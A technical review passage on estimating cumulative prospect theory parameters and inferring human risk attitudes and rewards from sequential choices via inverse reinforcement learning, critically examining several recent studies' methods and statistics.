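Choice sensitivity is easier to estimate when no other parameter can compensate for it. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, studied how 400 older adults navigated an imaginary supermarket. They fixed the reward function for everyone and fitted one coefficient like θ to each person's movements, along with four measures of how they spoke. In simulations, each estimate changed strongly with its own parameter and hardly at all with the others. The task involved no gambles, and the model had no exponent that could compensate for a change in θ.

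### What loss aversion trades off with

If the woman faces only losses, doubling λ and halving θ changes no prediction. Only mixed gambles, which offer both gains and losses, show how she weighs one against the other. *Theory as data compression* (2026) omits λ because its experiments had no mixed gambles.

A modeller who fits a single θ to separate sets of choices among gains and among losses would still get a value for λ, but it would depend on how consistently people choose among losses compared with gains. In *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods*, Balcombe and Fraser (2025) allowed the noise to differ between gains, losses and mixed gambles, and found that choices among gains were more predictable. With a single θ, that difference in noise could make the estimate of λ too low.

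Even with mixed gambles, λ is hard to separate from the loss exponent β because the two have similar effects. With the 1992 medians, a $50 loss has a felt value of −70 and a $100 loss −129. Lowering β from 0.88 to 0.70 and raising λ from 2.25 to 4.83 gives −75 and −121. This more than doubles the estimate of loss aversion but changes the felt value of any loss between $50 and $100 by no more than 7%.

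Loss aversion can appear even when λ equals 1. If the exponent is 0.70 for gains and 0.88 for losses, losing $100 feels 2.3 times as bad as winning $100 feels good. With the same exponents but amounts counted in cents, it feels 5.2 times as bad, so the ratio depends on the unit. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, reported that CPT can produce loss aversion in this way without its usual parameter, λ. They therefore gave gains and losses the same exponent, as many later researchers have done. This restriction makes λ easier to estimate, but if a person's exponents really differ, the estimate of λ will reflect that difference too.

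### Can fitting recover known parameters?

Nobody knows a real person's true λ, so researchers test their methods on simulated people. They set the parameters, generate choices from the model, fit the same model to those choices, and compare the estimates with the values they set.

Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, simulated choices in a common laboratory task in which people accept or reject 64 bets, each with an even chance of a gain or a loss. They simplified CPT by fixing both weights at one half and using one exponent, which left only α, λ and θ to estimate. Averaged over all simulations, the estimates accounted for 30% of the variation in the true values of λ, 11% for α and only 2% for θ.

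Those averages include simulations with deliberately unsuitable priors. The next table separates the results by prior for one set of simulations, in which gains went up to $40 and losses up to $20. The true parameters came from a distribution that Spektor and Kellen had fitted to real participants.

| Prior used in fitting | Variation recovered in λ | In α | In θ | 95% intervals for λ that contained the true value |
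|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true population | 74% | 42% | 7% | 66% |
| A different population | 72% | 33% | 2% | 31% |
| Flat | 52% | 29% | 6% | 78% |

Spektor and Kellen conclude that priors from earlier data don't reliably help. Their figures are a little more favourable, since even a prior from the wrong population ranked people by λ better than a flat prior did. But it made the fit badly overconfident, and fewer than a third of the 95% intervals contained the true value.

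The 66% in the first row is puzzling. If the true values come from the prior and the choices follow the model, 95% intervals should contain the truth 95% of the time on average, even if the choices provide little information, which should only make the intervals wider. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the sampling program or another part of the computation, and the recovery figures may be too pessimistic for the same reason. The failure to recover θ is harder to dismiss because it occurred with every prior.

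Some people's parameters are also harder to estimate than others'. Sloman and colleagues simulated 300 people choosing between the gambles in 200 random pairs, with only the exponent α unknown. The estimates clustered tightly around the truth for people with an exponent of 0.8 but spread widely for those with 0.2. A low exponent shrinks differences in value, so with θ fixed, most choices become nearly random. The researchers then selected the 200 pairs most sensitive to exponents between 0.1 and 0.3. This improved the estimates for exponents of 0.2 and 0.5 but made those for 0.8 slightly worse, so no fixed list of gambles is best for everybody.

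Estimates can improve slowly as more data of the same kind are added. In a separate task, Spektor and Kellen simulated people learning which of two options paid more often. When they doubled the number of trials from 100 to 200, the share of variation in choice sensitivity they recovered rose from 52% to 62%. Showing the simulated people what the other option would have paid raised it to 64% with only 100 trials.

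### Borrowing strength from other people

Hierarchical fitting estimates everybody at once. It assumes that each person's parameters come from a group distribution, whose average and spread the program also has to estimate. If φᵢ stands for person i's parameters, and μ and σ for the group's average and spread, then

posterior ∝ p(μ, σ) × Πᵢ [ p(φᵢ | μ, σ) × Lᵢ(φᵢ) ]

where Lᵢ is the likelihood of person i's choices. The group term pulls unusual estimates towards the average, and it pulls hardest when a person's own choices say little. Murphy and ten Brincke (2018), in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, describe this as a way to break near-ties between sets of parameters that fit a person's choices about equally well. They found that it made individual estimates more reliable.

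Nilsson and colleagues also tested a hierarchical fit on simulated choices, and it recovered the true parameters somewhat more accurately than fitting each person separately. However, as Scheibehenne and Pachur point out, the simulated people all had the same parameters. Pooling was therefore very unlikely to reduce accuracy, as it might with real people, whose parameters differ.

Scheibehenne and Pachur therefore used real choices from 64 people, who chose between pairs of gambles in two sessions a week apart, with 138 pairs in each session. The outcomes ranged from a loss of €1,000 to a gain of €1,200. At the end of each session, the experimenters played out one choice and paid participants in proportion to the result. When the researchers fitted each person's choices separately, the median estimates hardly changed over the week, with λ going from 1.12 to 1.20, α from 0.52 to 0.57 and θ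 from 0.46 to 0.44. An earlier analysis of the same data had also found that individual estimates were relatively stable.

The hierarchical fit brought each person's two estimates closer together, partly by pulling everyone's estimates toward the group average. The correlation between sessions, which shows whether the same people score high both times, was no higher overall, and for θ it was lower. The researchers also fitted a rival to CPT to the same choices, and there pooling reduced the correlation for choice sensitivity from 0.74 to 0.29. Some people had extreme values in both sessions, and pooling had treated these as errors.

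Pooling also changed the estimates of loss aversion, λ. It lowered λ in Scheibehenne and Pachur's study but had raised it in Nilsson and colleagues' study, which used a different weighting function. Estimates of λ are therefore hard to compare across studies that fit the model differently.

Retesting people on similar gambles a week later is also a weak test of stability. *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (Pachur et al., 2018) reports an experiment in which directing people's attention towards gains or losses systematically changed their fitted λ. A driver who has just passed an accident might look more loss-averse than she did the day before, even if her preferences haven't changed.

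### When a machine has seen only a few choices

A robot working beside someone for the first time may have only three choices to learn from, all of the same kind, rather than 138. If it can ask questions, it should choose ones for which the remaining explanations predict different answers, such as the question with the sure $8 after the one with the sure $100. Sloman and colleagues point to methods that avoid the trade-offs of a fixed list by adapting each question to the person's previous answers. A robot that can only watch has to wait for the person to face an informative choice.

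Until then, most of its information has to come from other people. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, observe that much of the literature estimates only some of CPT's parameters or takes values from earlier studies. Fixing a parameter at a published value is equivalent to using a prior with no uncertainty, which no evidence can change. A broad prior from similar people making similar choices is safer, because her own choices can gradually outweigh it.

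Kwon and colleagues warn that a robot with too little data could overfit, since CPT has more parameters than the noisy-rational model. Fitting a few choices well doesn't prevent this. All three explanations in the first table reproduce the 70% exactly, but their predictions of how often she would take the sure $8 differ by up to 45 percentage points. A robot that relied on just one of them would be overconfident. If it averaged the three predictions equally, it would predict that she takes the $8 about 61% of the time, and the spread between them would show that this estimate is still uncertain.

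## How are rewards and risk attitudes recovered from sequences of actions?

A person choosing between two gambles can treat each choice separately, but the woman driving to work decides at every junction, and each decision affects which ones she faces next. CPT describes how she values a single gamble, so a modeller applying it to a whole drive must first decide what counts as the gamble.

### One gamble or many

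Suppose a driver earns a $100 bonus for arriving on time, which requires all ten junctions on her route to be clear. Each is clear with probability 0.933, so her chance of the bonus is 50%. Whole-return CPT treats the drive as one gamble over the total reward, and with the 1992 median parameters a 50% chance has a weight of 0.42. Stepwise CPT applies the weights at every junction. A 93.3% chance has a weight of 0.76, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.066, so she acts as if the bonus were very unlikely. The result depends on how the modeller divides the road. With five junctions, each clear with probability 0.87, the same 50% chance has a weight of 0.14.

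Dividing the return into separate amounts also changes the effect of loss aversion. If she gains $50 in the morning and loses $40 in the afternoon, whole-return CPT treats the day as a $10 gain, with a felt value of 7.6. Valuing the two amounts separately gives 31.3 for the gain and −57.8 for the loss, a total of −26.5.

Stepwise CPT is popular mainly because it is easier to compute. Standard planning algorithms work backwards from the end of a task. They set each state's value to that of its best action, which is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Stepwise CPT keeps this recursion, called the Bellman equation, but replaces the average at each step with a CPT value. Whole-return CPT has no Bellman equation, as Lepel and Barakat (2024) point out in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*. The weight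 of an outcome depends on its rank among all possible totals, which can't be determined by looking only one step ahead.

### Plans that look wrong later

Under whole-return CPT, a person can also make a plan and later want to abandon it. Suppose a game has a 75% chance of ending with nothing. Otherwise she reaches a second stage, where she can take a sure $100 or an 80% chance of $130. At the start, her options are therefore a 25% chance of $100 or a 20% chance of $130. With the median parameters, the first has a value of 16.7 and the second 18.9, so she plans to gamble. But if she reaches the second stage, she is choosing between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130, and with the same parameters the sure $100 has the higher value.

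Her preferences don't change, but an observer who knew her plan might think she had made a mistake. A program that learns from her actions needs an assumption about whether she sticks to her plans, abandons them, or foresees that she will abandon them. Stepwise CPT avoids the conflict because it works out the last choice first and takes it as given when valuing the earlier ones.

Kahneman and Tversky tested a game of this form in their 1979 paper. Although people had to choose before the first stage, 78% chose the sure amount, apparently ignoring the risk that they would never reach the second stage. This result favours stepwise valuation, at least for short games with an obvious break between the stages. It is less clear that a driver treats ten junctions as ten separate gambles.

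### What she has already won

The best action can also depend on the past. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a person who reaches the same state with either nothing or €1,000 already earned. She can then take a sure €50 or a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing and to gamble if they have earned €1,000, a pattern economists call decreasing risk aversion.

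The example doesn't specify the chance of winning. At 40%, a person who maximises the expected square root of her total would behave as they describe:

| Already earned | Utility of the sure €50 | Expected utility of the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | √50 = 7.07 | 0.4 × √150 = 4.90 | Sure €50 |
| €1,000 | √1,050 = 32.40 | 0.4 × √1,150 + 0.6 × √1,000 = 32.54 | Gamble |

Whole-return CPT with the median parameters predicts the same switch if she still counts the €1,000 as a gain. If she has grown used to having it and it is now part of her reference point, the two situations are identical to her and she takes the €50 both times. CPT doesn't specify the reference point, so it doesn't determine whether her past winnings should affect her choice.

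Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a Markovian policy, which depends only on the current state. If the state leaves out past earnings, the woman seems to take the €50 on some days and gamble on others for no reason, and the learner treats the difference as noise. Lepel and Barakat cite a proof that, under expected utility, a Markovian policy is guaranteed to be good enough only if the utility curve is a straight line or an exponential. With CPT, even an exponential curve doesn't guarantee it. However, Lepel and Barakat prove that the current state, the time and the reward so far are sufficient, so a planner doesn't need the full history.

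Probability weighting can even make choosing at random the best strategy. Suppose the woman can have a 50% chance of $100, with a CPT value of 24.2, or a 5% chance of $320, with a value of 21.1. If she randomises, taking the second option with 20% probability and otherwise the first, she has a 1% chance of $320 and a 40% chance of $100. This mixture has a value of 27.3, more than either option alone, because she greatly overweights the 1% chance. People may not think of their own indecision as part of a gamble. But if someone randomised for this reason, a noisy-rational learner would attribute the randomness to carelessness.

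Attitudes to risk affect behaviour only where outcomes are uncertain. Lazzati and Metelli prove that when every action has a certain result, the utility curve makes no difference to the best plan. Ziebart and colleagues modelled taxi routes as deterministic, so under that model no amount of route data could reveal the drivers' attitudes to risk.

### Three partial versions of CPT

Researchers have proposed several ways to infer preferences from sequences of actions, each using only part of CPT. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply the value function v to differences between what happens and what the person expected. Tian and colleagues apply both v and probability weights at every step, but only to gains. Lazzati and Metelli apply a utility curve to the total reward and leave the probabilities unchanged.

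| Method | Rewards | Inferred from behaviour | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratliff and Mazumdar | Given | Shape of v, including loss aversion | Simulated agents |
| Tian and colleagues | Inferred | Rewards, γ and depth of reasoning | Simulated agents |
| Lazzati and Metelli | Given | A whole utility curve | 15 people and simulated agents |

So only Tian and colleagues do inverse reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The other two methods must be given what each step is worth, and they infer how the person deals with risk.

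### A learner that dislikes disappointment

Ratliff and Mazumdar start from Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error. For each state and action, a program stores an estimate Q of the future reward. After each step it calculates the surprise

y = r + d · max Q(next state) − Q(this state, this action)

where r is the reward it just received and d, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. It then adds a fraction of y to the old estimate. The risk-sensitive version adds a fraction of v(y) instead, where v is the value function of prospect theory. Outcomes therefore count as gains or losses relative to what the learner expected.

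The choice between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130 shows what difference this makes. The sure amount never surprises anyone, so its Q settles at 100. The gamble's Q settles where pleasant and unpleasant surprises balance:

0.8 × (130 − Q)^0.88 = 0.2 × 2.25 × Q^0.88

The solution is about 85.5, so the learner takes the sure $100. Standard CPT with the median parameters predicts the same choice, but only because it underweights the 80% chance. Here the probabilities are accurate, and the dislike of disappointment makes the gamble unattractive.

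The two explanations are hard to tell apart. With exponents of 1, the solution is 83.2, the same as for a person who gives the 80% chance a weight of 0.64 and has no loss aversion. In a longer version of the paper, *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Ratliff and Mazumdar note that their model can capture distorted probabilities when there are only two possible events. For anything more complicated, the model leaves out probability weighting.

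The usual value function also has an infinite slope at the reference point when its exponents are below 1, which is a problem because small surprises occur there all the time. Ratliff and Mazumdar shift each half of the curve slightly sideways, which makes the slope finite but keeps the overall shape. They prove that with this curve and bounded rewards, the learner's estimates converge with high probability.

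The inverse algorithm fits a person's parameters by maximum likelihood:

1. Guess the exponents α and β and the loss aversion λ.
2. Calculate the Q that a learner with these parameters would end up with.
3. Turn Q into choice probabilities with the noisy-rational formula.
4. Calculate how a small change in each parameter would change Q, and so the likelihood of the observed actions.
5. Adjust the parameters in the direction that raises the likelihood, and repeat from step 2.

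Step 4 is the main theoretical contribution. Q has no explicit formula because it comes from many rounds of updating, but Ratliff and Mazumdar show that a similar process gives its derivatives. The search can still get stuck at a local optimum, so they run it from five random starting points and keep the best result.

They tested the method on a simulated grid, where an agent moves in its chosen direction 93% of the time and in one of seven other directions the rest of the time. Two end squares have rewards of +1 and −1, and the squares between them have small positive or negative rewards. The agents' loss aversion (λ) ranged from 0.1, at which losses barely matter, to 5. From 1,000 trajectories of each agent, the algorithm learned policies that differed little from the true ones. The average difference in action probabilities, measured as total variation distance, was between 0.015 and 0.047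 with the original value function and between 0.010 and 0.013 with the smoothed one. A distance of 0.01 means that the learned policy assigns 1% of the probability to different actions. In another test, reported in the longer version, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trajectories.

The longer version also models passengers who decide whether to take a ride now or wait for a lower price. The prices and travel times come from Uber data for Washington, D.C., but the passengers are simulated. The expected reward of a ride is positive at the normal price and negative at 1.8 times that price, so gains and losses both occur. The learned policies were again close to the true ones, with average distances between 0.006 and 0.013 for passengers with the original value function. More loss-averse passengers were more likely to take the ride, which makes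 sense because satisfaction falls the longer they wait.

However, an algorithm can closely match an agent's policy without recovering the parameters behind it, so a close match is weak evidence that the inferred λ is right. In one experiment in the longer version, the true agent had a λ of 2 and different exponents for gains and losses. The algorithm fitted the agent's behaviour with an exponential curve, which has no loss aversion and no change of shape at the reference point. The average distance rose from 0.015 to 0.054, but the most likely route was still correct.

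The method also relies on information that a robot watching a stranger wouldn't have. In the experiments, the algorithm used the agent's rewards, discount factor, rationality coefficient θ and reference point of zero. Ratliff and Mazumdar leave estimating the reference point to future work.

### Two people leaving a room

Tian and colleagues infer the rewards as well, in a setting where two people have to leave a room through different doors without hitting an obstacle or each other. The physical result of every action is certain, so the only risk comes from not knowing what the other person will do.

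To predict what the other person will do, each player has to consider what that person predicts about her, and so on without end. The researchers limit this chain by giving each player a level of reasoning. A level-0 player mostly accommodates the other's next move. A level-1 player assumes the other is at level 0 and expects him to give way, while a level-2 player assumes the other is at level 1 and expects him to push ahead. They stop at level 2, citing experiments in which most people reasoned at most two levels deep.

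At each step, a player applies CPT to the other's possible actions. The value of a state is

V(s) = max over a of Σ ρ(a′) · (R + d · V(s′))^α

where a is her action, a′ is the other player's, R is her immediate reward and s′ is the state that follows. The weights ρ are the usual CPT weights, divided by their sum so that they total 1. Her choices then follow the noisy-rational formula with θ set to 1. Since the exponent α applies again at every step, a reward several steps away goes through the curve several times. This shrinks its influence in much the same way as impatience would, so a low α and a strong preference for early rewards can look alike.

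A program finds V by starting with arbitrary values and applying the formula repeatedly. Tian and colleagues prove that this converges if every reward is at least 1. Above 1, the slope of x^α is at most α, so each round shrinks the error. Near zero, the slope grows without bound, so a round could increase the error.

This condition is a serious restriction because, under CPT, shifting all rewards above 1 turns losses into gains and so removes loss aversion. The same shift would be harmless in an ordinary discounted problem that never ends, where adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy. In this game, a collision has a reward of 1 and so counts as the smallest available gain, although avoiding a collision is where one would expect loss aversion to matter.

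Inferring the rewards requires a second condition, which keeps the highest reward close to the lowest. With the exponent of 0.7 from the experiments, a lowest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible reward would be about 1.59.

The inverse algorithm assumes that each player's reward is a weighted sum of known features. It estimates the weights and γ, the parameter of the probability weighting function. It starts with a guess for these values and calculates how players at each level would behave. As it goes through a recorded trajectory, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each player is at each level. For example, if a player pushes ahead where a level-2 player would wait, level 1 becomes more likely. The algorithm then adjusts the weights and γ to make the recorded actions more likely, and repeats the calculation. This adjustment requires derivatives,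 but a formula that takes the maximum over actions changes abruptly when a different action becomes the best, so the algorithm uses a smooth approximation of the maximum.

They tested the algorithm on 100 synthetic demonstrations, each with a trajectory for both players. The simulated players had γ = 0.5 and α = 0.7 and a mixture of reasoning levels. Over 25 trials the learned rewards and γ moved close to the true values, and the algorithm identified the level correctly for 86% of one player's trajectories and 92% of the other's. The researchers compared the inferred rewards with those from a risk-neutral version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning:

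| Correlation with the true rewards | CPT with reasoning levels | Risk-neutral baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, linear | 0.865 | 0.615 |
| Player 2, linear | 0.893 | 0.462 |
| Player 1, rank | 0.824 | 0.529 |
| Player 2, rank | 0.763 | 0.471 |

The paper gives the baseline's average rank correlation as 0.371, but the two figures for the players average 0.500. This looks like a misprint, and the proposed method still does clearly better than the baseline if the average is 0.500.

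It is harder to say how much of the advantage comes from CPT, because the baseline also has no reasoning levels. It learns each player's rewards separately and assumes that each player knows the other's whole path in advance and responds to it. In a game where the only risk is the other player's behaviour, that assumption alone could make the baseline perform much worse. A fairer comparison would keep the reasoning levels and remove only the probability weights and the curved value function.

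The test was also as favourable as possible to the proposed method, since its model of behaviour was the one that had produced the demonstrations. Of the CPT parameters, it learned only γ. The experiment shows that the calculation can work when the model is correct, which a reader couldn't take for granted with 25 reward weights per player and hidden reasoning levels. There were no human data, so it can't show that the inferred rewards would be closer to what real people want. (The paper also examines how CPT changes the players' collision rates, which is a question about coordination.)

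### A utility curve for the total

Lazzati and Metelli's method keeps the dependence on past reward that the other two methods lose. They assume that a person chooses her policy to maximise the expected utility of her total reward, and they infer the utility curve, which can have any continuous shape that rises with the total. In one simulation they use a curve that is convex for small totals and concave for large ones, somewhat like CPT's value function. But the method doesn't distort probabilities, so it can't represent the Allais paradox.

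To find the best policy under a given utility curve, a planner adds the reward so far to the state, so "at junction five" becomes "at junction five with €130". It also replaces the original rewards with a single reward at the end, equal to the utility of the total. The best action then depends only on the current state, so the usual backward calculation works again.

The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each reward to a grid, so different histories often have the same rounded total. For a task with four states, five steps and rewards between 0 and 1, a grid spacing of 0.01 gives about 500 totals, or at most about 2,000 enlarged states. Their theoretical guarantees require a much finer grid. For an error of 0.1 with one such task and the steepest utility curves they allow in their experiments, the spacing would be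 less than a millionth.

One of their two algorithms, CATY-UL, checks whether a proposed utility curve fits the demonstrations. It estimates the average utility the person achieved, calculates the highest average she could have achieved under the same curve, and takes the difference. If the difference is small, the curve is compatible with her behaviour. When she has acted in several environments, the algorithm adds up the differences.

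TRACTOR-UL looks for a utility curve compatible with the person's behaviour. It starts with any rising curve, works out the best policy for it, simulates the totals that policy would produce, and compares them with the person's totals. If €1,000 is more common among the policy's totals than among hers, the algorithm lowers the utility of €1,000. If €150 is more common among hers, it raises the utility of €150. After each adjustment, it corrects the curve so that it never falls and isn't too steep. It repeats these steps and returns the average of the curves from all the rounds. Many curves usually fit the same behaviour, so this is only one possible answer.

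Both algorithms have guarantees about how many demonstrations they need. To check a single curve, the number grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations. In a guarantee that covers any number of curves at once, the number grows with the inverse fourth power, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many.

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab how they would play a game with four levels and five moves. At the second level, where everyone starts, a safe move pays €30. A greedy move pays €60 but has a one-in-five chance of dropping the player a level. An investing move pays nothing but has a one-in-three chance of raising the player a level. At the top level, the greedy move pays €1,000. The participants knew all the rules and said what they would do in 33 situations that differed in level, move number and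 money already won.

Ten of the 15 participants chose differently in otherwise identical situations depending on how much money they had already won. This is good evidence against the assumption that people consider only the current state, though the group was small and probably knew a lot about decision problems. The questions also stated how much the person had won so far, which may have encouraged participants to consider it, and drivers rarely keep such an explicit running total.

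A further comparison used the same answers to test particular utility curves. For each curve, the researchers calculated how far each participant's policy fell short of the best possible one, as a percentage of the best:

| Utility curve | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Money at face value | 28% |
| Square root of money | 13% |
| Money squared | 45% |
| Each participant's own curve from single gambles | 22% |

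Lazzati and Metelli conclude that the square root describes people better than risk neutrality. Their numbers are not convincing evidence for this, because the choice of curve itself changes the size of a shortfall. If someone were certain to end up with 28% less money than the best plan would give her, her shortfall would be 15% under the square-root curve and 48% under the square curve. These figures are close to those in the table, so the ranking could arise even if no curve described people better than another. For two of the participants, all four curves gave shortfalls of 1% or less.

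The last row of the table is relevant to whether a machine could measure someone's attitude to risk with simple gambles and use it to predict their choices in longer tasks. For eight amounts between €10 and €2,000, the researchers asked each participant what chance of winning €5,000 would be as good as receiving that amount for certain. They used the stated probability as the utility of that amount. The resulting curves did worse on average than a single square root curve for everybody. The researchers attributed this partly to people's limited ability to carry their attitude to one-off gambles over to a series of decisions.

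Probability weighting could also have distorted these curves. Someone whose utility is the square root of money, and who weights probabilities according to the 1992 median, would find €30 about as good as a 2% chance of €5,000 because she overweights that small chance. The method would then record a utility of 0.02 for the €30 instead of the correct 0.08.

TRACTOR-UL worked on one participant's answers and on random simulated tasks. Larger tasks, with up to 1,000 states and 20 actions, didn't require more rounds of adjustment, although each round took longer because the algorithm had to solve a larger planning problem. Adding environments did increase the number of rounds.

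### What full CPT costs to compute

None of the three methods applies all of CPT to the total reward. Lepel and Barakat show how a planner could do this if it already knew the person's value function, probability weights and reference point. They use a policy gradient method, in which a program runs a policy with adjustable parameters many times and changes the parameters to make the better runs more likely.

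In ordinary reinforcement learning, a run counts in proportion to its total reward. Lepel and Barakat prove that under CPT, a run with a total gain of R should count in proportion to

φ(R) = ∫₀^v(R) w⁺′( P(v(R′) > z) ) dz

Here R′ is the total from another run of the same policy, v(R′) counts as zero when R′ is a loss, and w⁺′ is the slope of the weighting function. Losses have a similar formula with a minus sign. The integral splits the felt value v(R) into small pieces, multiplies each piece by the slope at the share of runs that exceed it, and adds the results. With the median γ, the slope is about 3.1 where only 1% of runs do better and about 0.5 where 40% do. The program therefore gives the same amount of felt value about six times as much weight in its luckiest runs as near the middle. If the person doesn't distort probabilities or values, φ(R) equals R.

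The program can't score a run in isolation, because φ depends on how the run ranks among the others. It has to collect a batch of runs, sort them by total reward and estimate the shares from the sorted list. According to Lepel and Barakat, the number of runs needed for a good estimate grows only with the logarithm of the number of policy parameters. Earlier CPT methods, which change the parameters slightly and check whether the results improve, scale poorly when there are many parameters. The new method doesn't need a model of the environment, but it does need to try out policies in it.

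The program may still stop at a policy that small changes can't improve but that isn't the best one. Ordinary policy gradient methods have this weakness too, and CPT makes it worse because the value function and probability weights add more nonlinearity. This is a particular problem for inferring preferences, because if the planner stops at a poor policy when given the correct parameters, the learner may reject them because the person's behaviour doesn't match that policy.

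Inference also multiplies the amount of computation, because a learner has to plan again for each set of parameters it tries. Lepel and Barakat take the parameters as known and leave inferring them to future work. Inferring the rewards as well would be harder still. The reward so far has to be part of the state, but a learner that doesn't know the rewards can't calculate it. As Lazzati and Metelli explain, the state would then have to contain the full history of states and actions. Their small game has four levels and three possible moves at each turn, so there are up to 20,736 histories before the fifth move. If the game lasted ten moves, there could be more than five billion before the last one.

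## Does prospect theory explain the choices that noisy rationality misses?

Because long tasks raise many extra problems, most tests of CPT against noisy rationality use single choices. Kwon and colleagues ran three such comparisons. They asked drivers what they would do at a yellow light, asked people which of two towers they would build with a robot, and watched players navigate mazes. (They also had people build the towers with a real robot to see whether CPT improved the teamwork.) CPT predicted people's choices better in all three, but only the maze comparison tested it on choices the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

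### How far a prediction is from the truth

For the light and the towers, Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the actual choices and the predicted ones:

KL = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of people who chose an option, q is the share the model predicted, and the sum runs over the options. The divergence is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction gets worse. The researchers report its logarithm, so a lower score is better and a perfect prediction scores minus infinity. The table shows the scores when 84% of people choose the safe option.

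| Predicted share | KL divergence | Log KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.253 | −1.4 |
| 70% | 0.053 | −2.9 |
| 80% | 0.0053 | −5.2 |
| 83% | 0.00036 | −7.9 |
| 84% | 0 | −∞ |

The logarithm exaggerates small differences between good predictions. Moving a prediction from 80% to 83% improves the score by 2.7, while moving it from 50% to 70% improves the score by 1.6. With 50 participants, the standard error of an 84% share is about five percentage points, so we can't tell from the data whether 83% is a better prediction than 80%.

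### The yellow light

In the driving survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a smaller fine. The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time. Some questions stated this probability, while others said, for example, that the light had turned red for 19 of the last 380 cars that accelerated. People answered once with an eight-second limit and once without.

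In each of the eight conditions, most people stopped (55% to 80%). Stopping was the better choice when the light nearly always turned red, but the worse one when it rarely did. Averaged over the conditions, the log KL divergence was −5.7 for CPT and −3.3 for the noisy-rational model. If 65% of people had stopped, those scores would correspond to errors of about 4 and 13 percentage points. CPT was more accurate in the low-risk conditions, and the two models were about equally accurate in the high-risk ones.

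The noisy-rational model can't predict that a majority will choose the worse option, so its best possible prediction in the low-risk conditions was 50%. Predicting 50% everywhere would also have scored −3.3 on average. This is odd, because the model could have matched any majority for stopping in the high-risk conditions with a suitable rationality coefficient θ. The reported fit may therefore understate how well noisy rationality can do in those conditions.

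The survey provides evidence that people weren't choosing at random. When the expected rewards were far apart, they chose the better option 93% of the time. A noisy-rational model fits those answers only with a high θ, and the low-risk ones only with a θ of zero. This is the same conflict as in the example with the sure $100.

CPT can explain why people stop when the light rarely turns red. With the 1992 median parameters and no fine as the reference point, a 5% chance of losing $500 feels as bad as losing about $41 for certain, although its expected cost is $25. A driver would therefore stop if the late fine were less than $41. Kwon and colleagues don't report this calculation or the size of the late fine. But ordinary risk aversion also predicts stopping, because under a concave utility curve one large loss hurts more than many small ones with the same total. People might also stop because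 running a red light is illegal and dangerous, even if the survey mentions only a ticket.

### Twenty points for certain

Fifty people took part in the online cup-stacking study. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stayed up but fell 80% of the time, so its expected reward was 21. Participants read the rewards and watched five videos of each tower. The stable tower stayed up in all five, and the unstable one stayed up in one. After that, 84% of participants chose the stable tower.

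CPT scored −8.7 and the noisy-rational model scored −1.3, which is again almost exactly the score of a coin flip. CPT's score corresponds to an error of about 0.7 percentage points, far smaller than the uncertainty in the 84% itself.

The close match is unsurprising because the researchers fitted three parameters to that one percentage. The score is finite mainly because the fitting program samples parameters at random and rarely reproduces the percentage exactly. Stanford AI Lab's blog post about the research, *modeling risky humans*, shows that the researchers also scored the driving models on the choices used to fit them.

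In the same paper, CPT could also match simulated drivers who mostly accelerated even though the light turned red 95% of the time. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that the model handles aggressive drivers as well as cautious ones. This flexibility also means that matching any one percentage is a weak test of the theory.

The significance tests don't help, because they appear to count parameter samples as if they were people. For the online towers, the researchers report t(29) = −13.1. The 29 is the degrees of freedom, which is normally one less than the number of paired observations, so it matches the 30 parameter samples rather than the 50 participants. The driving survey fits the same explanation, since the paper reports t(239) and eight conditions with 30 samples each make 240 observations. Drawing more samples would make the results look more significant without adding any participants.

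Still, chance doesn't explain the noisy-rational model's failure. If 42 of 50 people take the sure points, a model that predicts 84% will do so makes their choices about 300,000 times as likely as a coin flip does. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard penalty for complexity, would divide that advantage by about seven for each extra parameter, so some attitude to risk is clearly worth adding. But a curved utility function can fit the 84% just as well as CPT while adding only one parameter, and CPT adds at least two, so the criterion favors the curved utility function.

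### The published parameters choose the wrong tower

Kwon and colleagues could have made a stricter test by fixing CPT's parameters before looking at the choices. With the 1992 medians and zero points as the reference point, the towers' values are

V(stable) = 20^0.88 ≈ 14.0

V(unstable) = w⁺(0.2) · 105^0.88 ≈ 0.261 × 60.1 ≈ 15.7

so CPT predicts that most people will build the unstable tower. The exponent alone would favour the stable one, but people with these parameters treat a 20% chance as if it were 26%, and that makes the gamble more attractive. The distinctive part of CPT, its probability weighting, therefore pushes the prediction in the wrong direction.

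The model can still fit the data with different parameters. With the same weighting, an exponent below about 0.81 gives the stable tower the higher value. Expected utility, which has no weighting, needs much less curvature, and an exponent below 0.97 is enough. If utility is the square root of points, a θ of about 0.68 predicts 84%.

A person might choose the stable tower without disliking risk. The unstable tower has the higher expected reward only if it stays up more than about 19% of the time. Participants had to estimate that probability from five videos, which aren't enough for anyone to distinguish 19% from 20%. Someone who slightly underestimated the probability might choose the stable tower to maximise her expected points, but the model would count her choice as suboptimal.

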